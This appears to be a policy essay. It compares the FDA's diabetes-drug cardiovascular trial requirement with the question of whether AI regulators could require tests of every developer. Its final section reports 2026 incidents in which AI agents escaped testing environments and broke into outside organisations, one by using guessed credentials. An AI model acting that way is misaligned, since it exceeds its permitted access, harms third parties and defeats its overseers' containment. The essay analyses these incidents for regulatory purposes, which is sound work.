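Soon after the guidance appeared, Robert Heine, who led diabetes drug development at Eli Lilly, acknowledged that it might double the cost of a programme, Managed Healthcare Executive reported in *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy*. The same article put worldwide sales of diabetes drugs at $23 billion a year. If each of Ratner's 26 trials had cost $500 million, the total would have been $13 billion, or roughly 6 per cent of ten years' sales at that level. Green warned that companies might pass the cost on to patients. Nissen, whose analyses of muraglitazar and rosiglitazone had helped bring about the policy, told AJMC that relaxing it was unlikely to make the drugs cheaper.

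The sales figure shows that the industry as a whole could afford the trials, but not that each company could, or that a company would think a particular drug worth the expense. A sponsor decides one drug at a time, and half a billion dollars is a lot to risk on the fifth drug in its class.

### Fewer drugs entering phase 2

The best evidence on abandoned drugs comes from a study of two large commercial databases, published in 2017. The researchers compared diabetes drugs with drugs for other digestive and metabolic conditions, before and after the guidance. The comparison group matters because a recession or a merger might slow every company's research at once. Relative to that group, the rate at which diabetes drugs entered phase 2 fell by 31 per cent. Among the diabetes drugs that remained, 72 per cent worked through a novel mechanism, up from 49 per cent before.

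Together, the two results suggest which kinds of drugs stopped entering phase 2. The table starts from 100 drugs that would have entered phase 2 without the guidance and assumes that the share of novel drugs would otherwise have stayed at its earlier level.

| | Without the guidance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs entering phase 2 | 100 | 69 |
| Novel mechanism | 49 | 50 |
| Familiar mechanism | 51 | 19 |

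On these figures, almost all of the loss was in drugs that worked like existing ones, whose numbers dropped by more than 60 per cent. This makes commercial sense, because a company that must run the same expensive trial for every new drug will prefer to spend the money on one that could stand out.

Patients may have lost more than copies of existing drugs. Liraglutide and semaglutide were both later members of a family that began with exenatide, and they have the clearest heart benefits in it. Extra drugs of one kind can also push prices down. The researchers found no measurable improvement in how well the drugs entering phase 3 lowered blood sugar, so the shift towards novelty had not yet produced better drugs by that measure. They also found no change in the number of drugs entering phase 1 or phase 3, which is a little odd if the guidance was holding back development. One explanation is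 that companies had already been dropping many drugs of the missing kind after phase 2.

The comparison group can't account for causes that affected only diabetes. The rosiglitazone scare, for example, came the year before the guidance and might have frightened investors even if the FDA had done nothing. In January 2018 an expert panel in *Diabetes Care* denied that the trials were discouraging drug development, though it agreed that they added to drug costs. The 31 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with the panel's view, unless most of the missing drugs would have been of little value.

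### A model of lives lost to the 2008 guidance

In 2014 another group published a model meant to weigh the requirement's benefits against its harms in years of life. They compared the heart-risk evidence that the FDA expected before approval under its December 2008 guidance with what it had proposed in a draft that February. They simulated a stream of diabetes drugs, some of them dangerous to the heart, and added up the effects on patients over 35 years.

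| Effect of the December 2008 guidance | Million years of life |
|---|---|
| Less exposure to drugs that harm the heart | +0.02 |
| Later access to new drugs | −0.18 |
| Fewer new drugs | −1.64 |
| Total | −1.80 |

In the model, the loss from fewer drugs is 82 times the gain in safety, so the result depends on the estimate of that loss, which assumes that research budgets stay constant. If each drug's trials cost more and the budget is fixed, companies must develop fewer drugs. The assumption is reasonable for a single company in a single year but doubtful for an industry over decades, since a company that expects a profit can raise more money. The result also depends on each missing drug being worth a good deal to patients, but the 2017 figures suggest that the missing drugs were mostly similar to those already on sale.

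The table leaves out the benefits found in the outcome trials, because the first of these findings came in 2015. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, according to the slides from the meeting that Chong introduced, 172 of 4,687 patients on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes (3.7 per cent), against 137 of 2,333 on placebo (5.9 per cent). That is 22 fewer deaths for every 1,000 patients over about three years. If a million equally sick people took the drug for that long, about 22,000 of them would avoid a cardiovascular death, and even one more year of life for each would match the entire safety benefit in the model. Making up the full 1.8 million years would take something like ten million such patients, with eight extra years of life for each death avoided. That is a stretch, but it puts the benefit of the discovery on the same scale as the supposed loss.

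### Whether clean results made the trials unnecessary

Ratner argued that the FDA should not make companies run a study that will show no effect, but nobody knew beforehand that the studies would show none. If one new diabetes drug in ten had been dangerous, there would still have been a 43 per cent chance that eight in a row were harmless. The eight clean trials that the FDA had in 2018 were therefore compatible with a fairly serious danger. They rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only the possibility that more than 31 per cent of such drugs are dangerous. With the 15 completed trials that Green counted, the limit falls to 18 per cent. Because the drugs came mostly from three families, the results are not fully independent and the true limits are higher.

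Clean results should nevertheless lower a regulator's estimate of the risk from the next drug. Suppose that in 2008 the FDA had put the chance that a new diabetes drug was harmful at one in ten, about as confidently as if it had seen one harmful drug among ten earlier ones. After eight harmless drugs the estimate would fall to one in 18, and after 15 to one in 25. Trials that were well worth running at the start become harder to justify as harmless results accumulate. Goldfine, who had sat on the 2008 panel, co-wrote a 2016 article suggesting that it was time to reassess, on the grounds that there was no longer any reason to expect a diabetes drug to raise heart risk.

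Defenders of the policy can answer that the record includes only the drugs that companies chose to develop knowing they would have to run an outcome trial. A sponsor whose early trials showed a drug like muraglitazar would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on an outcome trial that the drug would probably fail. It would be wiser to stop, and the drug would never appear in any count of harms. Managed Healthcare Executive reported the same prediction from critics, who feared that companies would cancel any drug that showed signs of cardiovascular events.

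Both sides are describing companies' decisions to cancel drugs on early data, which are a crude guide. With only 40 events, a cut-off at an estimated hazard ratio of 1.3 flags harmless drugs as well as dangerous ones. If one drug in ten raises the risk by half, nearly three-quarters of the drugs that companies cancelled on such a signal would have been harmless. So deterrence probably kept some dangerous drugs off the market, along with some safe ones. The 2017 researchers measured how novel the missing drugs were, not how they affected the heart, so the number in either group is a guess.

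Taylor and Leslie, in *Cardiovascular outcome trials of diabetes drugs*, agreed with Goldfine's group that new drugs were unlikely to raise heart risk. They still wanted the trials to continue because the trials had incidentally revealed side effects, namely amputations and bone fractures, and possibly heart failure and bladder cancer. Such side effects are uncommon and take time to develop, so a six-month trial of blood sugar will seldom reveal them. Both men had worked for companies that sell diabetes drugs.

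They were less impressed by the benefits. Patients on placebo spent years with an average HbA1c of around 8 per cent in most of the trials, and about 8.5 per cent in SUSTAIN-6. The diabetes researcher Saul Genuth had told the 2008 panel that it would be unethical to leave anyone above 8 per cent for four or five years. High blood sugar put those patients' eyes and kidneys at risk, and the difference in blood sugar between the groups makes the results harder to interpret. If a drug slowed kidney disease, lower blood sugar may have been part of the reason, and any drug that lowered it equally might have done the same. But lower blood sugar cannot explain empagliflozin's effect on deaths.

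Without the requirement, companies probably would not have found the cardiovascular benefits as early. Before 2015, sponsors had little reason to run a large, expensive trial on the chance that a diabetes drug prevented heart deaths. EMPA-REG OUTCOME changed that incentive. In December 2016 the FDA allowed empagliflozin's label to claim that it reduces cardiovascular death, the first such claim for a diabetes drug, according to Turner. Liraglutide gained a cardiovascular claim in 2017 and canagliflozin in 2018. By the time the FDA reconsidered the requirement, companies had their own reason to run the trials, so the case for compelling them was weaker than in 2008.

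### The panel of October 2018

The panel met on 24 and 25 October. FDA's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) records general agreement that the 2008 guidance had been good for patients and doctors, and members described it as "incredibly impactful". They then voted 10 to 9 that sponsors should still have to exclude an unacceptable heart risk for every new drug, whether or not there was any sign of one.

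The vote makes the panel look more divided than it was. Some members voted no because of the question's wording about the absence of a signal. BioCentury's *FDA panel backs shifting diabetes CV safety studies to premarket* (2018) attributed the split to a confusing question, and reported that the panel wanted to soften or drop the large post-approval trials and collect better evidence before approval. AJMC expected from the same vote that large outcome trials would remain part of the approval process. Both readings are defensible, because a member could vote yes and still want a much smaller test.

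All the members wanted a simpler policy. They all supported including patients at higher heart risk in phase 2 and phase 3 trials, but warned against studying only such patients. They wanted sponsors to study heart failure, kidney disease and blocked arteries in the legs as well as heart attacks and strokes. They disagreed about whether sponsors still needed independent committees to judge each event. A few members thought one drug's result could be applied to another in its class if the second drug had shown no signal of its own. Most thought it could not, since nobody knew how the drugs produced their effects on the heart.

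Most members also wanted to replace the two risk margins, 1.8 before approval and 1.3 after, with a single test. Many favoured requiring companies to rule out a risk ratio of 1.5 before approval, with no second margin to meet afterwards. The table shows how that would have affected a drug that truly raises the risk by 30 per cent.

| Margin | Events needed | Chance that the harmful drug passes |
|---|---|---|
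| 1.8, before approval | 122 | 44% |
| 1.5, before approval | 256 | 21% |
| 1.3, usually after approval | 611 | 2.5% |

The single test would have kept more harmful drugs off the market at the outset than the 2008 scheme, and would have needed less than half as many events as the full scheme. But it would have let one in five harmful drugs through permanently, whereas the scheme's later trial would have caught nearly all of them. This was a sensible trade-off because the danger now looked rare.

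The outside experts disagreed about cheaper methods. Ratner favoured randomised trials run through existing patient registries, trials whose plan changes as results arrive, and observational studies, which he thought could give similar answers. Green and Marc Sabatine, a Harvard cardiologist who ran the group behind SAVOR, accepted that the trials could be simpler but thought nothing could replace randomised outcome trials. They had the better argument about observational studies of health records, because doctors don't prescribe at random, and the difference in risk between patients who receive one drug and those who receive another can easily be as large as the 30 per cent increase that the FDA was trying to rule out.

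### The withdrawal and the 2020 draft

On 9 March 2020 the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and published a draft to replace it, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020). The draft contains no risk margin. In it, the FDA asks sponsors for a minimum amount of experience with the drug before they apply for approval.

| Experience with the new drug | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Total exposure in phase 3 | 4,000 patient-years |
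| Patients treated for at least 1 year | 1,500 |
| Patients treated for at least 2 years | 500 |
| Patients with moderate or severe kidney disease (stage 3 or 4) | 500 |
| Patients with established cardiovascular disease | 600 |
| Patients over 65 | 600 |

One patient may count in several of the last three rows, but at least 1,200 people should fall into one or more of them. Sponsors should still use rigorous methods to collect data on heart events and have the events adjudicated. If a safety concern comes up during development, the FDA may ask for enough events to rule out a meaningful risk, and it expects to settle this with the sponsor before phase 3. Whether trials are needed after approval would depend on safety signals from the drug itself, rather than on what the agency called a "one-size-fits-all approach".

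The withdrawal took effect immediately, while the replacement was open for comment until June 2020. In the Federal Register notice, the FDA asked basic questions, such as whether to count patients or patient-years and which illnesses to include, and it received four comments. The FDA appears not to have finished the document, since the notice's page listed no final version as of July 2026. So for more than six years the agency's only general statement on the subject has been a draft marked "Not for Implementation" on every page, though sponsors still have good reason to follow it.

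In FDA (2020), the press release announcing the change, Yanoff said that sponsors had shown that new drugs for type 2 diabetes "do not have excess ischemic cardiovascular risk" (ischemic means caused by reduced blood flow). This is true of the drugs that companies had tested, but a drug that works in a new way could still carry excess risk. Green had made the same point to the panel, saying that she did not want to settle the matter for good based on ten or so drugs.

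The new minimums are in some ways a return to the old ones, since in 2008 the FDA was already asking for about 1,500 patients treated for a year. The draft adds the two-year group and the older and sicker patients. If 1 per cent of patients had a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death each year, 4,000 patient-years on the drug and as many on a comparator would produce 80 events, slightly too few for a good chance of ruling out even a doubling of the risk. The draft sets no minimum for the comparison group, so the count could be lower.

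Another test of the replacement is how likely it would be to detect the harms that the outcome trials revealed. The next table applies the rates from those trials to 4,000 patient-years on the drug and 4,000 on placebo, and gives the chance of finding a statistically significant excess of each harm.

| Harm | Expected cases, drug v placebo | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure with saxagliptin | 66 v 53 | 24% |
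| Amputation with canagliflozin | 25 v 14 | 45% |
| Eye complications with semaglutide | 58 v 33 | 71% |

These chances are too high, because they assume patients as sick as those in the outcome trials, and the draft requires only 600 patients with cardiovascular disease. Still, they are well above what was possible with the 2008 applications. The FDA has given up fairly precise information about heart attacks for rougher information about many possible harms, which is close to what its panel had asked for.

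The agency could have taken a middle course by dropping the trial for drugs in families with a good record and keeping it for new mechanisms, where the clean results are least informative. The objection is that companies had responded to the 2008 policy by moving towards new mechanisms, and testing only novel drugs would have rewarded them for going back to copying existing ones. Even so, the narrower requirement fits the evidence about heart risk better than either the old policy or the new one.

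### Tirzepatide and SURPASS-CVOT

After the panel, BioCentury's *Cashing out CVOT* (2018) predicted that ending the requirement might save companies less than it seemed, because many would still want a claim of heart benefit on the label. Scrip's headline, *Diabetes Drug CV Outcomes Trials May Be Needed For Market Success*, made the same point. The first big example is Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, a weekly injection that imitates two gut hormones, GLP-1 and GIP.

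*Tirzepatide*, a review of the drug, reports that Lilly pooled heart events from its ordinary trials for its application and found a hazard ratio of 0.81. Most of the events came from one trial, SURPASS-4, which had a ratio of 0.74 and a confidence interval from 0.51 to 1.08. That upper limit is below 1.3, so with a similar result across the whole programme, Lilly would generally not have needed a further trial even under the 2008 policy.

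Lilly still ran a cardiovascular outcomes trial of tirzepatide, SURPASS-CVOT, after the FDA withdrew its guidance. Screening began on 29 May 2020, less than three months after the withdrawal, and continued for two years (American College of Cardiology, *SURPASS-CVOT*, 2026). *Cardiovascular Outcomes with Tirzepatide versus Dulaglutide in Type 2 Diabetes* (Nicholls, Pavo and colleagues, 2025) compares tirzepatide with dulaglutide, an older drug that imitates GLP-1 alone. The analysis covered 6,586 patients on tirzepatide and 6,579 on dulaglutide, all with diseased arteries.

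| Result | Tirzepatide | Dulaglutide |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 801 (12.2%) | 862 (13.1%) |
| Change in body weight | −11.6% | −4.8% |
| Change in systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | −6.2 | −4.1 |

*GIP in Cardiovascular and Kidney Disease* gives a hazard ratio of 0.92 for tirzepatide against dulaglutide, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.01. Tirzepatide was therefore no worse than dulaglutide, but the trial narrowly failed to show that it was better. The trial had 1,663 events, far more than the 611 needed for a 1.3 margin.

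An earlier trial, REWIND, had found that dulaglutide reduced cardiovascular events. Investigators then judged it unethical to give patients with heart disease a placebo, so they chose a different comparator, as Diabetes on the Net explains. The policy's success had made its standard placebo-controlled design obsolete. Sabatine had warned the 2018 panel that this would happen as benefits emerged for a whole family of drugs.

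When a trial has no placebo group, investigators have to estimate how the new drug would have compared with placebo. *Transitioning to active-controlled trials to evaluate cardiovascular safety and efficacy* (McGuire, D'Alessio and colleagues, 2022) lists this "imputed placebo" method among its topics. The simplest version multiplies the new drug's hazard ratio against the comparator by the comparator's hazard ratio against placebo. Tirzepatide's hazard ratio against dulaglutide was 0.92, and dulaglutide's against placebo in REWIND was 0.88, so tirzepatide's against placebo would be about 0.81. The calculation assumes that dulaglutide worked equally well in both trials, though their patients and background treatment differed. Lilly employees and Nissen helped write the paper.

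SURPASS-CVOT is weak evidence of how companies behave without the requirement. A trial of 13,000 people can't be planned in eleven weeks, so Lilly must have designed it while the old guidance still applied. Lilly also had good reason to hope for a heart claim, since other drugs that imitate GLP-1 had won one. Better evidence would come from companies whose drugs will probably turn out neutral, because they would pay the same money for a result that earns them little. Scrip reported that Merck requested a heart claim for sitagliptin based on TECOS, which had found no difference from placebo, and that the FDA refused. Voluntary trials will tend to leave out such drugs, even though a neutral trial, SAVOR, revealed saxagliptin's link with heart failure.

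### A cheaper test for QT and none for diabetes

The thorough QT study is also no longer the standard test. Sponsors can now measure the QT interval within a trial they were running anyway, but the requirement to measure it remains, and the limit is still 10 milliseconds.

The requirements ended differently partly because their tests differed in how often they found the effect they were designed to detect. A QT requirement is easy to defend when about one report in six identifies a positive drug. The diabetes trials never found an excess of heart attacks and strokes, and each cost perhaps half a billion dollars. Another reason is that the size of a QT study depends on how well analysts use the readings, so a better model could shrink it. An outcome trial can't shrink this way because it needs enough heart attacks and strokes to occur, and better analysis can't add any.

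Researchers could also check the cheaper QT method against drugs whose effect was already known, as Darpo and colleagues did. A similar check on registry trials or health records would need a diabetes drug known to raise the rate of heart attacks by about 30 per cent. Since the re-examination of the RECORD trial, nobody can say confidently that rosiglitazone, once the obvious candidate, has this effect.

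## Whether AI testing bodies could require tests of every developer

By September 2026, three AI developers had reported the same kind of failure within a few months. An OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model taking a cybersecurity test broke into three real companies, using guessed credentials and details it had found on the web. The pattern is similar to that of the QT drugs in the 1990s.

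Drug regulators could respond to harms by requiring tests of every company because they had three powers. The FDA receives every company's trial results, can refuse to approve a drug, and since 2007 has been able to order more trials after approval. The table compares the position of AI testing bodies in December 2026.

| Body | Obtain every company's results | Refuse or condition release | Order further tests |
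|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Only what companies agree to share | No | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Only what companies agree to share | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, on request | No approval stage, but it can have a model restricted or recalled | Not directly, but it can test models itself and penalise inadequate testing |
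| California and New York | Some incident reports and safety documents | No | No |
| White House, under its Accord | Only by agreement | No | No |

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The British government set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory power over developers, so its staff test models, often before release, with the companies' agreement.

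The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements did not let it block a release, and no statute requires other developers to sign similar agreements.

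With voluntary access, an institute can run the same test on several companies' models and notice a shared harm that each company would miss in its own results. But a developer that expects its model to do badly has the most reason to decline, and the institute can't make it take part.

The United States briefly had a compulsory version of the first power. A 2023 executive order by President Biden used a wartime production law to make developers of the largest models report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Because a new president can cancel such an order, it is a weak basis for testing that may take years. The FDA's diabetes policy, by comparison, rested on statutes and lasted through parts of three presidencies.

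Other American agencies can demand documents for their own purposes. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report listed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Such an inquiry could show what happened at two companies, but it isn't a system for testing every other developer's models.

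In September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. The bill would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). After 40 days at that rate, a company would owe $10 million for one violation, the most the FDA can collect in one proceeding over a missed trial.

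### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU has gone much further. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that number in about 12 days.

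The threshold determines which models are covered, much as E14 covers drugs that enter the bloodstream. A regulator can apply it before a model has caused harm and without knowing what might make the model dangerous. Like E14, it also covers many products that will never cause the harm being tested for. The European Commission can add a model below the threshold if it judges that model to be as capable as those above, and a developer can argue that its model should not be covered.

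Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, according to the text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*.

So every developer of such a model already has a legal duty to test it, whether or not the model has caused problems. In that sense the EU has a class-wide testing requirement, but unlike E14, the Act does not specify a test or set a limit. Under Article 55, two developers could run quite different evaluations and each claim that its own was state of the art.

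### What the AI Office can enforce

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which formally holds the powers. The duties on developers began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models and require changes. It can also fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

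In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus. The Commission had proposed delaying some duties on high-risk uses of AI, such as those in hiring or policing, to as late as December 2027. Christoph, writing while negotiations continued, noted that the proposal did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

The Commission first used its new powers to request information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that on 24 August it sent formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. Mills counts more than 30 companies that received requests, far more than the few that had publicly reported a model breaking out. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Constantin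 (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

The Commission therefore has the first of the three powers and has used it on companies that had shown no problem. A request must concern the developer's compliance with the Act, but the Commission does not have to suspect the developer of anything. The FDA would learn much less from such a request because sponsors already send it their complete data with each application.

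Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient before it sent its requests. Soares says OpenAI also failed to submit a report required by the Act about a May incident in which its models escaped testing and interacted with RubyGems, a library of software for programmers.

That omission points to a difference from medicine. A doctor who sees a patient collapse can report it without asking the drug company, but when a model escapes during a company's internal test, the company may be the only one that knows. The Commission's scientific advisers have raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

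### Evaluating a model directly

If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it demand access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and the computers that run the model, up to everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the developer can't follow what the evaluators are doing. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

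Testing every developer would be difficult for the Commission because its own staff or experts must design and run the tests when it evaluates a model. Drug sponsors, by contrast, pay for their own thorough QT studies and outcome trials, and the FDA reviews the results. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, counted 38 people in the new enforcement team, or roughly one for each company that received a request. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

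A team of that size could evaluate a few models closely but could not keep testing every new version of all of them. A class-wide requirement would have to make developers run the test, with the Commission checking a sample.

The Commission's power to require changes does not quite allow it to order a specified test. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure. The Commission can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. It can require the provider to reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The first kind does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to test, and the second requires evidence about the particular model.

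The Commission could still get a test indirectly. It can fine a provider for breaking the Act, including Article 55. A provider in talks with the Commission can also offer a commitment to address a systemic risk, which the Commission can make legally binding. The Commission could seek the same commitment from each developer in turn, much as the FDA sent its standard letter to one diabetes company after another. But a developer whose model had caused no trouble would have little reason to offer one unless it expected a fine otherwise.

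### An alert about one model

Under the AI Act, a scientific panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office and can warn it through a "qualified alert" if a simple majority agrees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. If it issued an alert about one of those models, could the Commission then require a test of all the others?

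The alert would not be enough by itself to require tests of every developer. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have reason to suspect that "a general-purpose AI model" poses a concrete identifiable risk, and the alert must give the facts and the provider's contact point. The Commission may then use its powers to assess "the matter", which could be read broadly, but the power to evaluate in the European Commission's *Article 92* refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". An alert about an OpenAI model would not naturally cover a model from the French developer Mistral.

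The panel could issue a separate alert about each model and argue that the models are similar. The FDA reasoned this way in its letters to diabetes companies, but its statute expressly allows evidence from related drugs. A "concrete identifiable" risk is harder to show for a model that has not itself shown a problem. The panel would have a better argument if researchers found a common cause, such as a training method that several developers use, just as they traced QT prolongation in many drugs to the hERG channel.

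The Commission has an easier route that needs no alert. It can evaluate a model to check whether the provider is complying with the Act if the information the provider supplied is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, wording that leaves room for investigations at other times. It could therefore ask every provider whether and how it had tested for breakouts, then evaluate the models of those that answered poorly. The incident at one company would prompt the question, but the legal basis would be each provider's own duty under Article 55.

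The code of practice could name a specific test. The AI Office arranged for independent experts to draft the code with developers and others. According to Christoph, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and Meta has not. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show it another way and can expect more requests for information. If the code named a breakout test, every developer would have to run it or explain why its own method was as good.

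Sponsors were in much the same position under the FDA's 2008 guidance, but the threat behind the code is weaker. An AI developer that ignores the code can release its model and risk a fine later. To defend the fine in the EU's courts, the Commission would have to show that the developer had broken the Act, and skipping a test in a voluntary code would not prove that.

### Models that have not been released

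The EU is weakest on the second power, control over market entry. A company needs no approval to release a general-purpose model in Europe. The Commission can act afterwards, and in September 2026, after the agent incidents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of recalling models, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. But people who have downloaded a model's published weights can keep using them after a recall.

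The Commission can also order urgent interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market. To do so, it must find a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that looks sufficient at first sight, that the provider has broken the law. Failing to test for a known danger might meet the second condition, because inadequate testing breaches Article 55. This power is the closest the Commission comes to refusing approval, but unlike the FDA, it has to make the case against each model.

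It is also disputed whether the Act applies to models that a company is still testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the law excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" leaves out development and testing. But the Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

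An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position in the Euronews report. The Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but it could act once a model had escaped and affected the EU market, as the official thought had happened with Hugging Face. That is a workable way to respond to an accident, but it does not give the Commission a basis for requiring safer tests beforehand.

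The dispute matters less for a test that developers must complete by a model's release. Once the model is on the market, the research exemption no longer applies, and the Commission can ask for evidence that the developer tested it properly. The dispute matters a great deal for models that never reach the market. A company might keep its most capable model for internal use, and that model could escape as easily as one meant for sale. The FDA has no equivalent gap, because a sponsor must submit its plans before giving a new drug to anyone in a trial.

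Withdrawing one model would also do little to prevent the next incident. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and is using another. Drug regulators faced the same difficulty when they withdrew terfenadine. Pandit suggests regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until its developer solves the problem.

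### State laws on incidents

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

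These laws could help a state recognise a harm common to several companies' products. From 2027, California is to publish anonymised summaries of the reports it receives. But the state counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer whose agent broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody might have nothing to report. A drug regulator with a similar rule would receive reports of deaths from torsade but not of the longer QT intervals that can precede it.

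Neither law allows the state to require every developer to run a particular test. Each developer chooses its own evaluations and describes them in its framework. If three companies reported similar incidents, California could warn other developers and ask its legislature for more authority.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to an Arnold & Porter advisory of November 2026.

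The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when a White House task force met the companies. Each company must now form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, Reuters reported in December. Board reviews also have a January date, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

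The Accord is class-wide in one respect, since all six companies must hire an auditor, even those whose models have caused no known incident. But it requires an inspection rather than a particular test. An auditor can check whether a company follows its own procedures, and two companies with different procedures could both pass. Standards for internal controls would make the audits easier to compare, but only a shared test would show whether one company's model is more likely to escape than another's.

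A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty, though it would be embarrassed and might fear that the government would then legislate. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. Companies outside the Accord, including Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and every Chinese developer, face neither pressure directly.

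### Could a voluntary test become standard?

Drug companies followed FDA guidance because the agency could refuse to approve their drugs. AI companies would need some other reason to run a voluntary test.

A government department could require tests through procurement by refusing to buy any model whose developer had not run a named test and shared the results. It would not need a new general power over developers, since a buyer can usually set conditions. The pressure on a developer would depend on how much it wanted the contract. A developer that sells mainly to consumers could do without the contract, and a government that depended on one model might hesitate to enforce the condition.

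Insurers could require a test before covering a developer against claims for damage by its agents. The lawsuits that followed the Hugging Face breach give developers a reason to want such cover. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and a handful of incidents in one summer provides little data. They also care about losses that someone could sue over, so their tests would leave out some of the harms that most worry governments.

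Drug companies have sometimes chosen to run expensive trials, as Lilly did with tirzepatide, because a good result would help sell the drug. An AI developer gains less from showing that its model does not break out of a test environment, because most customers assume it doesn't. The code of practice offers developers a modest reward, which is fewer questions from EU regulators.

Competition could work in favour of a shared requirement. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that companies still face strong competitive pressure to move quickly. A developer that spends a month on extra testing loses ground if its rivals don't, but it may readily accept the delay if they all face it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed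 the idea. Their support suggests that some companies might welcome a class-wide test, though a general slowdown is easier to support than a test their own models might fail.

### Arguments for and against new powers

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, used the FDA as its model in *Safe before sale* (2023). It argued that developers should have to demonstrate safety to a regulator at set points, and that industry fees should help pay for the oversight. The American AI Now Institute studied the same agency in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and emphasised control over market entry, the point at which a company has most to gain by cooperating.

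The spread of QT testing among companies that at first opposed it supports them on that point. In the 2026 incidents, the AI Office found the companies' first documents insufficient, which adds evidence about voluntary disclosure. In the same position, Britain's institute and the American centre would have had no further recourse.

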